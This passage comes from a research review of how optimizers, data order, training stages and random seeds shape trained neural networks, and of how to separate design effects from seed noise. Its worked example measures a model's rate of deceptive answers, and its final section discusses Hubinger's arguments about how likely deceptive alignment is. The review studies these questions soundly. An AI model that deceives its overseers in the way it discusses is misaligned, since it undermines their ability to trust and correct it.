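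Experiments have given conflicting results about which solution is better. Wilson and colleagues trained networks on four image and language tasks, with five random starts each, and the adaptive methods did worse than gradient descent on unseen data, even when their training loss was as low or lower. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports the opposite on a synthetic task with clusters of points in two classes. Gradient descent drew a straight boundary between the classes, while Adam drew a curved one that was closer to the best possible boundary and more accurate on new points. Here, gradient descent did worse because of its tendency to find simple solutions, often called simplicity bias.

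Recent work on Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, helps explain the disagreement. A layer's weights form a matrix, and any change to that matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each with its own strength (its singular value). Muon sets all the strengths to one, so weak patterns in the gradient change the weights as fast as strong ones.

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compare gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon on a two-layer network without nonlinearities. Gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, and a pattern of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. The simplified Muon learns all the patterns at once, at the same speed, and finishes each in time proportional to √s. With two patterns of strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weak one as the strong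 one, while the simplified Muon takes half as long.

They then tested a nonlinear network on images of handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. Both cues were perfectly reliable in training. To see which one a network relied on, the researchers showed it digits with the pixel in the position for a different digit. After training on identical images, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the version that uses random batches) relied more on the digit's shape, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because it concentrated on the more prominent feature, which was then the digit. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on the pixel instead, and Muon did better.

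In another of their tasks, networks with equal training loss behaved differently. A network had to translate the numbers 1 to 4 into fixed outputs. It had seven input channels, each with its own code for the numbers, and seven output channels. Training covered 14 of the 49 possible pairings of input and output channels, and networks trained with SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly. The SGD network also handled the unseen pairings, so it had found a common representation of the four numbers. The Muon network had in effect memorized each pairing separately. Comparing SGD with full Muon gave a similar result in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer learned to count round a circle of eight numbers in various step sizes, and only the SGD version extended this well to a step of −2, which was missing from training.

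Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a far more favourable conclusion about Muon in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained image classifiers and language models of 124 and 354 million weights, then tested them on corrupted images and text and on new tasks. Models trained with Muon did better than those trained with Adam throughout, and better than those trained with SGD on images (SGD doesn't train such language models effectively). Every optimizer had the same training budget, so Muon's faster progress may account for part of its lead. Ruan and colleagues prove an advantage at equal training loss, but only for a simplified one-layer problem.

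The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. In both, Muon's networks had a higher effective rank, meaning they spread information over more independent directions. Spreading information this way probably helps when damage to an image removes only some cues, and probably hurts when the task calls for one compact rule for all cases. So the optimizer has a consistent effect on what a network learns, but whether that effect is an improvement depends on the data and the test.

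The choice of optimizer also affects how much a network forgets. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should use the optimizer to select the kind of solution they want, as they already do with architecture. In one demonstration, they trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task in succession, using SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) or Shampoo, which also takes account of how a change to one weight affects the gradients of others. In each of ten trials, all three optimizers started from the same weights. The networks trained with Shampoo remembered the earlier tasks best, and their representations had a lower effective rank.

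Pascanu and colleagues expected this result because they reasoned that a more compact representation leaves more room for later tasks. Their tests are tiny, and they describe them as closer to thought experiments than to a method. Shampoo lowered the effective rank while Muon raised it, which is hard to explain with a simple theory because both optimizers treat the weights as a matrix rather than one by one. However, the tasks and comparisons were different, and none of these papers tested both optimizers on the same problem.

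In their other example, the developer picks the property in advance. If an optimizer scales each weight's update by the current size of that weight, small weights hardly move, and training finds a solution that relies on a small number of large weights. The developer can then delete most of the small ones with little loss of accuracy, but training is slower and more delicate.

### The order of the data

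Curriculum learning presents training examples in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. Language models typically train on each text only once in pretraining, so the order determines what a model has already learned when it reaches a given text.

The largest controlled test here is in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026). They cut a large text collection into samples of 2,048 tokens and trained models with 14 million to 410 million weights on the same samples in four orders, for up to 300 billion tokens. One order was random, and the other three sorted the samples by how early in life people learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. They trained a model with a billion weights on only the random and verb-variety orders.

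Elgaar and Amiri divided each run into phases, using the statistical method that Hu and colleagues had applied to runs with different seeds. All four orders went through the same sequence of phases and differed mainly in how long they spent in each. In the smallest models, random order produced noisier gradients, meaning that the gradients from individual batches varied more relative to their average. In models with up to 160 million weights, random order also led to a late deterioration in the output layer that did not occur with the sorted orders. The differences had narrowed by 410 million weights. Reversing the verb order in a small model removed much of that order's advantage in accuracy, so the direction of the sorting mattered.

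It is less clear which aspect of the order mattered. The collection contains code, scientific abstracts and ordinary web pages, and sorting by word frequency moved much of the code to the beginning and much of the web text to the end. As Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge, a curriculum meant to control linguistic difficulty therefore also changed the order of subjects. They trained several seeds only for the two smallest sizes, so it is hard to compare the effect of order with seed variance in the larger models. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison, in which two runs of a model with about 350 million weights differ only in the order of the early examples. The runs share their starting weights, examples and learning-rate schedule, and at every position in the sequence they draw on the same subject area.

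Curricula can also seem to work because the run stops before it reaches the worst data. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) checks this for three curricula whose results peaked before training ended. The experimenters took the data each run had used up to its peak, shuffled them and trained again. The shuffled runs did better than a run on randomly chosen data, which suggests that selecting data helps, but worse than the ordered runs. This comparison somewhat favours the ordered runs, because the cut-off was the point where they happened to do best.

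Order has a larger effect when whole classes arrive one after another. Singh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Learn*, trained networks on five image classes, one class at a time, showing each image once, and tried all 120 possible orders. Accuracy and forgetting varied considerably, with a few very good orders and many similarly poor ones. Orders that worked well for one training algorithm tended to work well for the others. Orders that kept similar-looking classes far apart also tended to do well, so a program could use class similarity to pick out many of the best ones in advance.

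In ordinary image training, by contrast, easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random orders gave comparable results in a study cited by Singh and colleagues, though order mattered more when training was short. This fits the other evidence, because a network that makes repeated passes through shuffled data has many chances to make up for an unhelpful start, which it lacks in a single pass through separate blocks.

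A network may retain a trace of the order of its training data even when that order has no obvious effect on its behaviour. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a language model with a billion weights on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. The sets were alike except for the people in them. The researchers replaced the names with meaningless aliases so that the model couldn't use information from pretraining. They then recorded the model's activations, the values its internal units take, as it processed questions about each alias.

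The experimenters averaged the activations for each set and projected the six averages onto a plane. The averages lay roughly on a straight line, in the order of training. A linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with about 90 per cent accuracy, including people left out of the probe's training data. When they mixed all the sets from the start of training, the probe did no better than chance.

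The trace was also hard to remove. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for another 30 epochs on all six sets mixed together, so that nothing in the training rewarded keeping the distinction. The probe was still right about 63 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They suggest that gradient descent has no pressure to erase a difference that doesn't interfere with the training objective. The probe result doesn't show that the model uses the information, but after extra fine-tuning the model could report the training stage of unfamiliar aliases with about 80 per cent accuracy, so it can at least access it.

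### What one stage leaves for the next

When training has two stages with recipes c₁ and c₂, the final model is

θ_T = T_{c₂}(T_{c₁}(θ_0))

Swapping the two maps generally changes the result. The two-weight model can illustrate this if stage A trains on the earlier example, input (1, 2) with target 1, and stage B trains on input (1, 0) with target 0.5.

- A, then B: gradient descent goes from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.4) and then to (0.5, 0.4). The final model is right on B and outputs 1.3 instead of 1 on A.
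- B, then A: gradient descent goes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) and then to (0.6, 0.2). The final model is right on A and outputs 0.6 instead of 0.5 on B.

The data and the optimizer are the same in both cases. With either order, the model fits the later example better, so the errors fall on different examples, and they also differ in size. Training on both examples together would have fitted both exactly.

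In a large network, an early stage of training can also affect how well later stages work. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) introduced the term "ossification" for what happens when pretraining leaves a network's weights unable to absorb new information well. The idea came from evidence that a developer with unlimited data for the target task might do better to train on that data alone. What the network had learned too firmly in pretraining would then hinder it.

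*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that a training stage can improve a model yet make it a worse starting point for the next stage. The study used a four-billion-weight "student" model and a larger "teacher", both from the Qwen3 family. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions to mathematics problems, and training pulls its probability for each token towards the teacher's. Before distillation, the researchers trained the student in one of two ways. Reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, brought it to 38.5 per cent on a set of mathematics and science tests, within 3.6 points of the teacher, but distillation then lowered its score to 28.4 per cent. A short round of fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions improved the student much less, but its score then reached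 35.4 per cent in distillation and did not fall back.

The student that got worse was still moving closer to the teacher in its token probabilities, which is what distillation is supposed to achieve. It met the objective of the later stage while losing the skill from the earlier one. Acikgoz and colleagues also compared students that had reached similar accuracy through either distillation or fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then improved the distilled students more, and the gap grew with further training. Two models with similar accuracy can therefore respond differently to the same next stage.

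*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports another difference that appears only later in training. It trains pairs of models on web text, then on material about music, then on general instructions. The models in each pair differ only in whether the first stage also included some of the music material. Early exposure helped the models retain what they knew about music after the final stage, but their performance straight after the music stage did not predict the size of the benefit.

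Changing the order of stages doesn't always matter. *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025) fine-tunes a seven-billion-weight language model on question answering and on summarization, in both orders and in alternation. The scores were almost identical:

| Order | Question answering (F1) | Summarization (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions first | 70.5 | 40.9 |
| Summaries first | 70.4 | 40.8 |
| Alternating | 70.3 | 40.7 |

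The recipe explains this result because each stage trained only its own adapter, a small set of added weights, so the second stage could not overwrite the first stage's training. The result is weak evidence about the more common arrangement, in which successive stages update the same weights.

There is less evidence on that arrangement. *CLASS-IT* (2025), a study of instruction tuning for very small language models, finds that training on conversations and question answering one after the other was consistently better than mixing them, while the order seemed less important. Putting conversations first looked slightly better, but this may be because the two datasets differed in size. *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (2026) compares only two of the six possible orders of its three stages because fine-tuning its eight-billion-weight model in all six would have taken too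 much computing.

### Same features, different encodings

A recipe can also change how a network reaches a solution, for example by delaying it. The extreme case is grokking, the long delay between memorization and learning the general rule that appeared in the remainder task of the seed experiments. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (*Grokking vs. Learning*, 2025) asked whether a network that groks ends up different from one that learns steadily. They kept the data, architecture and regularization fixed and multiplied the initial weights by a chosen factor. Large factors produced grokking and small ones produced steady learning.

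One task was the same remainder problem. The other was to classify 16-by-16 grids of up and down arrows, taken from a physics model of magnetism, as ordered or disordered. In the arrow task, every unit in the final layer tracked the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring arrows point in opposite directions. This was true of both the networks that had grokked and those that had learned steadily. In the remainder task, both kinds of network broke the numbers down into waves, with each unit responding mainly to a single frequency.

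The agreement on the arrow task is weaker evidence than it looks. To get one clear feature to compare, the experimenters included training grids that the main alternative feature, the overall balance of up and down, would misclassify. This also left the networks less freedom to differ. The experimenters did not steer the networks this way in the remainder task.

The difference lay in how efficiently the networks encoded these features. Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted growing fractions of each network's weights, smallest first, and measured the accuracy that remained. If a is the accuracy averaged over all fractions, from none of the weights to all of them, they define compressibility as

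c = 1 / (1 − a)

An average accuracy of 0.8 gives a compressibility of 5, and 0.96 gives 25. In the remainder task, steadily trained networks became more compressible as the initial weights got smaller, whereas all the grokked networks were about equally compressible. When the experimenters also strengthened weight decay, they could remove 95 per cent of a steadily trained network's weights with a 5 per cent drop in accuracy. That network was about five times as compressible as their most compressible grokked network. In the arrow task, the initial scale had no clear effect on compressibility.

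*Same features, different encodings*, a conference presentation of the project by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, adds a third task, recognizing handwritten digits. Across all three tasks, they again report that both routes produced the same features, with encodings that could differ in efficiency by up to a factor of ten. The extra compressibility in the remainder task disappeared when the experimenters raised the batch size from 64 to 200, so it came from a combination of settings and not from steady learning itself.

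## Do design choices decide how much noise matters, and how can the two be separated?

Let G be some measured property of a final model, such as the percentage of test questions it answers deceptively. G varies between recipes and also between runs of one recipe. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, splits its variance accordingly:

Var(G) = Var_c(E[G | c]) + E_c(Var[G | c])

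- c is the recipe, treated as a draw from some set of recipes with stated probabilities.
- E[G | c] is the average of G over all runs of recipe c. The first term is the variance of these averages from one recipe to another, and it measures the effect of design choices.
- Var[G | c] is the variance among runs of recipe c. The second term averages this over the recipes, and it measures the effect of training noise.

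The formula holds because the difference between a run and the overall average equals the difference between the run and its recipe's average, plus the difference between that average and the overall one. Squaring this sum and averaging over runs gives the formula's two terms, plus a cross term that is zero because the first difference averages to zero within every recipe.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model on each of two curricula, using four seeds per curriculum, and measures the percentage of deceptive answers in each run.

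| Curriculum | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 30 | 34 | 8 | 32 | 26 | 110 |

The overall mean is 19 and each curriculum's mean is 7 away from it, so the choice of curriculum accounts for a variance of 7² = 49. The noise accounts for a variance of 56, the average of 2 and 110. The choice therefore contributes 47 per cent of the total variance of 105, and the noise 53 per cent.

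But a noise variance of 56 describes neither curriculum, because the seed hardly matters under A and matters a great deal under B. The developer's choice of curriculum therefore affects both the average and the seed variance, but the formula counts the second effect as noise. Switching from B to A removes nearly all of this noise, even if the developer doesn't control any seeds.

Most of the noise comes from one run, seed 3 under B. Without that run, B would have a mean of 32 and a variance of 2.7, and the choice would account for 98 per cent of the total variance. The calculation also treats the four runs as everything the recipe could produce. If they are a sample, part of the gap between the two means is due to noise. Correcting for this gives a variance of about 40 from the choice and 75 from noise, which lowers the choice's share to 35 per cent.

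### Choices have no natural distribution

Rerunning a recipe with a new seed produces a draw from a distribution determined by the recipe and the random number generator. Design choices such as the curriculum and optimizer have no such distribution, so someone has to decide which settings to include and how much weight to give each. The share of variation attributed to design choices depends on that decision.

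The eight runs above illustrate this. If developers used curriculum A nine times out of ten, the choice would account for a variance of 17.6 and the noise for 12.8, so the choice's share would be 58 per cent. If they used B nine times out of ten, the choice would still account for 17.6 but the noise would account for 99.2, so the choice's share would be 15 per cent, even though the models are the same.

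The variance due to a design choice also depends on the range of settings compared. If G changes in proportion to some setting, doubling the range of that setting quadruples this variance. Suzuki and colleagues' comparison of seeds with learning rates, for example, holds only for learning rates spanning a factor of ten. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026), a study of representation learning, trained models with 50 combinations of hyperparameters spanning orders of magnitude. It reports no mean or standard deviation across them because averaging over different values "is not meaningful".

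Researchers can estimate how much real developers' settings vary. Bouthillier and colleagues did something like this by repeating searches for good hyperparameters, including grid searches with slightly altered ranges. Their approach captures chance variation within one way of searching, but not the full range of recipes a developer could have used. Reporting the effect of a specific change, together with the seed variance before and after it, is usually more informative. In the example, moving from A to B raises the mean by 14 points and the standard deviation from 1.4 to 10.5.

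### Settings that make training more or less stable

Kwok and colleagues found direct evidence that the recipe affects how much a small disturbance matters. They changed the settings of their image classifiers one at a time and again measured the loss barriers between disturbed and undisturbed copies.

| Change to the recipe | Effect on stability |
|---|---|
| Warm-up (the gradual rise of the learning rate at the start) ten times as long | More stable |
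| Batches four times as large | More stable |
| Wider network with fewer layers and a similar number of weights | More stable; the strongest effect |
| Adam instead of SGD | Less stable |
| Weight decay | Less stable |

Combining the wide network with the long warm-up reduced sensitivity more than either did alone, though some early sensitivity remained. Kwok and colleagues speculate that wide networks may train more like linear models, and that Adam and weight decay may lead training into regions where the loss curves more sharply.

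Pretraining is also a design choice, and its effect on stability depends on the task. Fine-tuning an image classifier was more stable when it had been pretrained on a collection with 100 classes and was fine-tuned on one with ten than the other way round. On two of the BERT tasks, the most heavily pretrained version was the least stable and had lower test accuracy than earlier versions. Kwok and colleagues suggest that it may have fitted its pretraining data too closely and become brittle.

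*Beyond Success Rates* (2026) calculated the spread in performance between seeds separately for each configuration of four reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from recorded experience. With two of the algorithms, the more successful configurations often varied more, while with a third they varied less in two of the environments. Improving a configuration's average performance therefore doesn't reliably make its results more repeatable.

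A design choice can even remove the effect of a source of noise. Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, and the order of those examples can strongly affect the answers. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) cites earlier findings that this sensitivity disappears when the examples are selected by a more sophisticated method than random sampling. This involves prompting rather than training, but the interaction between design choice and noise is the same kind.

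### Does training forget the scale of the initial weights?

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained 6,250 image classifiers to find out when a property of the starting weights still affects the final model. They drew the weights from the bell curve described earlier, but with variance σ²/n instead of 2/n, and tried 25 values of the scale σ from 0.1 to 2.5. They tested each scale with every pairing of five optimizers and five batch sizes, using ten seeds per combination. Each model was a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with an initial learning rate of 0.001.

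The scale is a design choice, so the study measures the lasting effect of a choice and not seed variance, although the scale and the seed both act through θ_0. Das and colleagues define initialization memory as

memory = max over σ of E_s[m(σ, s)] − min over σ of E_s[m(σ, s)]

Here m is test accuracy, s is the seed and E_s is the average over seeds. The results below are for batches of 128, in per cent or percentage points.

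| Recipe | Accuracy at σ = 0.1 | Accuracy at σ = 2.5 | Spread across scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 85.0 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| Adam, same learning rate | 86.9 | 84.5 | 4.3 |
| SGD, tuned | 94.2 | 94.2 | 0.0 |

With the low learning rate, SGD fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training examples at every scale, but its test accuracy was 26.5 points lower at the worst scale than at the best. AdamW and Muon behaved much like Adam, with spreads of 4.7 and 4.0 points. The tuned recipe used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation. Das and colleagues tested it only at the two extreme scales, so results could still differ at scales in between.

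The choice of optimizer also changed the seed variance. The law of total variance gives a rough breakdown for five of the scales, using the published means and standard deviations. The scale accounts for 99.6 per cent of the variance in test accuracy under low-learning-rate SGD, but only about a third under Adam. The share is lower under Adam because the scale has a much smaller effect and because the average seed variance is larger, at 2.7 squared percentage points compared with 0.3.

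Much of Adam's seed variance seems to come from the rule for selecting the final model. Das and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss. At the smallest scale, the validation accuracy of these versions had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across seeds, compared with 0.3 points at epoch 300 of the same runs. The lowest loss came at around epoch 35 on average, but the timing varied so much that the selected networks were at very different stages of training.

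Batch size had an even larger effect on the variation between seeds under the tuned SGD recipe. At the smallest scale, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.1 points with batches of 128 and 6.4 points with batches of 16. With the small batches, some runs nearly diverged in the first epoch and never fully recovered. Das and colleagues expect that a warm-up would fix this.

### The forgetting clocks

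A model with only two weights, u and v, helps to explain why some recipes forget the initial scale. It multiplies its input by both weights, so every pair with the same product computes the same function. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product uv, the gradient is gv for u and gu for v. One step of gradient descent then gives

u′² − v′² = (1 − η²g²) · (u² − v²)

With extremely small steps, the factor in the first bracket is practically 1, and u² − v² keeps its initial value throughout training. If the correct product is 1, training that starts from (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1), while training that starts from (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49). The two models make the same predictions, but their final weights depend on their starting weights. In a nonlinear network, this dependence can also affect predictions on new inputs.

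Larger steps erode the trace in proportion to η². Weight decay of strength λ also shrinks it, by a factor of about 1 − 2ηλ per step, and this is usually faster when η is small. Adaptive optimizers rescale the gradients of u and v separately, so u² − v² can change in proportion to η itself. From this reasoning, Das and colleagues derive three "clocks", each a sum over all update steps k:

- SGD: (1/b) · Σ η_k², where b is the batch size
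- Weight decay: λ · Σ η_k
- Adaptive optimizers: Σ η_k

The first clock includes batch size because smaller batches produce noisier gradients, which help erase the trace. Forgetting should depend on how far a clock has advanced rather than on the number of epochs. In the low-learning-rate SGD runs with batches of 128, the first clock reaches only about 0.0007 after 300 epochs. After 5,000 epochs it reaches 0.012, and the spread across scales hardly changes, though this test used a single seed. With batches of 16 and a learning rate ten times as high, the clock reaches about 4.7 after 300 epochs, and the spread drops from 22.8 points to 9.7.

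The same explanation fits weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128, the spread is 17.4 points when the weight decay setting gives a clock of 0.94, and 0.9 points when it gives a clock of 4.7. For Adam, the same calculation gives a clock of about 94.

The clocks are approximate, and Das and colleagues call them organizing principles rather than theorems about real networks. The third clock is the least secure explanation of forgetting. If both weights are positive, a sign-based optimizer moves u and v by equal amounts, so it changes u² − v² but preserves u − v, which also depends on the starting weights. The accuracy figures are better evidence than this derivation that Adam forgets the scale. All the experiments used one family of image classifiers on one small dataset, so whether language models forget in the same way is an open question.

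Kwok and colleagues tested whether two nearly identical runs end in the same basin, while Das and colleagues tested whether average accuracy depends on the initial scale. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kwok and colleagues found that Adam and weight decay make training less stable, and that larger batches make it more stable. Das and colleagues found that Adam and weight decay make accuracy less dependent on the initial scale, and that larger batches make it more dependent. Adam could scatter runs across many basins of similar quality, wherever they started. This would fit Jordan's finding that the seed affects which images a network gets wrong much more than how many. The explanation is a conjecture, since neither group measured both quantities.

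### Accounting for the sources of noise

Before these studies, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) had made the most thorough attempt to measure the sources of variance. They used five tasks, including image classification, language understanding and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source of noise, they trained with 200 seeds while holding the other sources fixed. Resampling the training data had the largest effect. The initial weights generally contributed less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the data. Repeating the hyperparameter search with the other noise fixed contributed, on average, about as much variance as the initial weights.

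Jordan's finding that the variances from different sources of noise do not add together seems to hold for language models too. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested one with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances added together, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Each estimate comes from only five runs.

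A newer study, *The FID Lottery* (2026), extends this kind of analysis to image generators. FID measures how much a collection of generated images differs statistically from real ones. Across 25 training runs of one recipe, FID's standard deviation was 0.44, about three times the 0.14 from generating new collections with the same trained model. The study also pairs each of ten sets of initial weights with each of 15 combinations of data order and other training noise. This can show whether initial weights that give good results still do so when the rest of the noise changes, which varying one source at a time cannot show.

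### Design effects that may only be seed variance

Researchers who compare only one run per recipe can easily mistake a lucky seed for a better design. In a small study, *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence*, Chan (2026) tested whether an ancient Chinese ordering of 64 symbols could improve language model training. The model had about 11.5 million weights, and each run lasted five minutes. Chan used the sequence to raise and lower the learning rate, and compared it with two control patterns, one of them random. The score was validation loss in bits per byte, where lower is better.

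The unmodified recipe scored 1.753. The two controls scored 1.731 and 1.732, an apparent gain of about 0.02, though nobody had designed their patterns to help. Chan then trained the unmodified recipe with 30 seeds. The scores ranged from 1.732 to 1.773, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so two runs of the same recipe could differ by 0.041, nearly twice the apparent gain. Chan concludes that the gains fall within seed variance. The ancient sequence, at the same strength as the controls, scored 1.785, worse than any of the 30 seeds.

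Comparing against the range of seeds is a crude test, however. Both controls scored about as well as the best of the 30 ordinary runs, more than 2.5 standard deviations better than the average. An ordinary run would rarely score that well, so the experiment neither establishes a gain nor rules one out. Running the control patterns with 30 seeds too would be a much better test.

Running more seeds might not have revealed a problem in Chan's curriculum experiment. On an Nvidia graphics card, shuffling the batches improved the score from 1.719 to 1.614, and five other ways of buffering or reordering them also helped. On an Apple computer with different software, no ordering produced a gain larger than the variation between seeds. Chan suspects that a tool for speeding up code on the first machine interacted with data order. If so, the same false benefit would have appeared with every seed on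 that machine. This explanation is uncertain because the second experiment also measured the difficulty of the batches differently.

Larger models have similar problems. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and found that many benchmark scores varied greatly across eight seeds, even when the data order was fixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared versions of a tool that breaks a network's activations into separate features. The same version came first with all three training seeds on only nine of the 34 measures of quality.

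Error bars on test scores often miss this variation because they account only for the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation from training was about twice as large as the usual error bar. The paper treats the spread across seeds as "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all" and as the baseline for judging any claimed effect of a recipe.

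### An experiment that can separate choice from noise

A sound experiment crosses the choices with the seeds, which means running every recipe with every seed. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) does this in reinforcement learning, training two architectures on the same 30 seeds and testing each trained agent repeatedly on a set of maps. For each architecture, it divides the variation in scores into four parts:

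score = average + seed + map + (seed × map) + noise

The seed term captures real differences between trained agents, and the map term captures maps that are harder for all of them. The seed × map term covers cases where an agent from one seed does unusually well on a particular map. The last term is the variation between repeated attempts by the same agent on the same map.

Without repeated tests, measurement error can look like seed variance, as in Jordan's accuracy figures. If a model gave deceptive answers 12 per cent of the time and the developer asked it 100 questions, sampling error alone would produce a variance of about 10.6 squared percentage points, five times the seed variance of curriculum A. With 10,000 questions, that variance would be about 0.1.

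Using the same seeds for both recipes also allows paired comparisons. If A and B are the scores of two recipes on one seed, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

Pairing runs by seed helps if a seed that is good for one recipe tends to be good for the other, so that their results have positive covariance. This is doubtful in long training from random weights, where changing a single weight can produce nearly as much disagreement between runs as a new seed. It is more plausible for short fine-tuning runs that start from the same model.

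*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested an extra stage of training on synthetic data before ordinary pretraining, with paired comparisons of models with three billion weights. It used three seeds with the extra stage and three without. In every category of downstream task, the effect had the same direction for all three seeds. That agreement is encouraging but weak evidence for any single category, since three effects equally likely to be positive or negative would all have the same sign one time in four. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

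The number of seeds an experiment needs depends on the question, and estimating a variance takes more runs than estimating a mean. If results follow a bell curve, an estimate of seed variance has a standard error of about 100 per cent of the true variance with three seeds, 47 per cent with ten and 26 per cent with 30. Rare failures are even harder to measure. If one run in ten fails, there is a 73 per cent chance that three seeds will all succeed, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. When one recipe is much noisier than another, as in the worked example, it makes sense to use more seeds for the noisier recipe.

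The experimenter must also decide which sources of noise to vary. Varying one source at a time helps to identify where the noise comes from. To compare the average performance of two recipes, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources as possible. If k runs share some of their noise, the variance of their average is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · V

where V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the average correlation between runs. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.55V, slightly worse than two fully independent runs. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 brings it down to 0.19V. Their cheaper procedure tunes the hyperparameters only once but varies everything else, and took 21 hours where the full one took 1,070.

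They also suggest judging a recipe by how often one of its runs beats a run of the other recipe, and propose 75 per cent as the threshold for a meaningful difference. In the worked example, the run from curriculum B has a higher rate of deception than the run from A in 12 of the 16 possible pairings, or exactly 75 per cent. The result would also have to be statistically distinguishable from 50 per cent, and four runs per curriculum are too few to show that. In simulations, comparing single runs missed about 75 per cent of meaningful differences, while this test missed about 30 per cent.

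Finally, recipes should be compared at the same training loss when the aim is to learn which solutions they favour. Otherwise, a recipe may look different just because it learns faster. In the experiments of Das and colleagues, the small ResNet-9 fitted nearly all the training data at every initial scale, so the scale affected which of several well-fitting solutions SGD found. In the deeper ResNet-56, with the same optimizer and batches of 128, training accuracy fell from 82 to 61 per cent as the scale increased, so the fall in test accuracy largely reflects a failure to train.

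If the faster run is stopped early to equalize the loss, its learning rate may still be high, while the slower run has finished its schedule. It is better to choose the length of each schedule so that both runs finish at about the same loss. A developer with a fixed budget will also want to compare the runs at equal cost, but that comparison combines the speed of learning with any tendency to reach one solution rather than another.

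## Does sensitivity to design choices count as path dependence?

An experiment that crosses curricula with seeds can show that the curriculum affects the final model, but researchers disagree about whether to call this path dependence. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the term can mislead readers. If researchers call training "path dependent" based on an experiment that varied only the seed, readers may conclude that curricula matter too, or that early steps matter more than late ones.

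### Hubinger's high and low views

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes two ways inductive bias might work. On the high path-dependence view, training runs can end in very different models depending on the route they take. Judging how likely a particular final model is then requires considering what structure must exist before it can form, how many changes lead to it, and how much each change improves performance. On the low path-dependence view, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happens early on, so the data and a suitable measure of simplicity would be enough to predict the result.

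Hubinger's evidence for the high path-dependence view comes from repeated runs of a single set-up. One example is the BERT experiment by McCoy and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models scored equally well on the standard test but very differently on sentences where a shortcut fails. Another is reinforcement learning, where the same set-up sometimes learns a task well and sometimes learns almost nothing. The third is a paper showing that researchers who rerun the same training and publish the best result become much more likely to report a statistically significant effect.

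In all three examples, the recipe stays fixed and only the noise changes, so they are evidence of seed variance. They don't show what happens when a developer changes the recipe. They also don't show at what point in the run the difference arose, although Hubinger infers that something in the training dynamics must have caused the BERT models to diverge.

To support the view that path dependence is low, he cites grokking, since a network that groks eventually converges on the exact rule, apparently regardless of what happened in the long period before. He also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that the probability of gradient descent producing a given trained model is similar to the probability of getting that model by drawing weights at random from the initial distribution and keeping only draws that perform well. This suggests that the step-by-step behaviour of gradient descent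 adds little to the inductive bias.

Neither argument is conclusive. Manning-Coe and colleagues found that networks which had grokked used the same features as networks which had learned steadily, but could encode them much less efficiently, so how a network learned still affected the result. A reader of Hubinger's later writing on the subject objected to the comparison with random draws, arguing that large systems use AdamW rather than plain gradient descent and that weight decay is probably a strong part of their inductive bias. In 2022, Hubinger considered both views plausible but leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

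### Eight properties under one name

In their post from the same year, Hebbar and Hubinger break sensitivity to the details of training down into eight properties:

- how much the final models vary across seeds;
- how much they change if the set-up changes slightly;
- whether differing models fall into a few distinct clusters or spread along a continuum;
- whether a run that enters a cluster stays in it;
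- how well the model halfway through training predicts the final one;
- how much early interventions affect the final model;
- whether circuits (groups of units that carry out a particular computation) survive from early training to the end;
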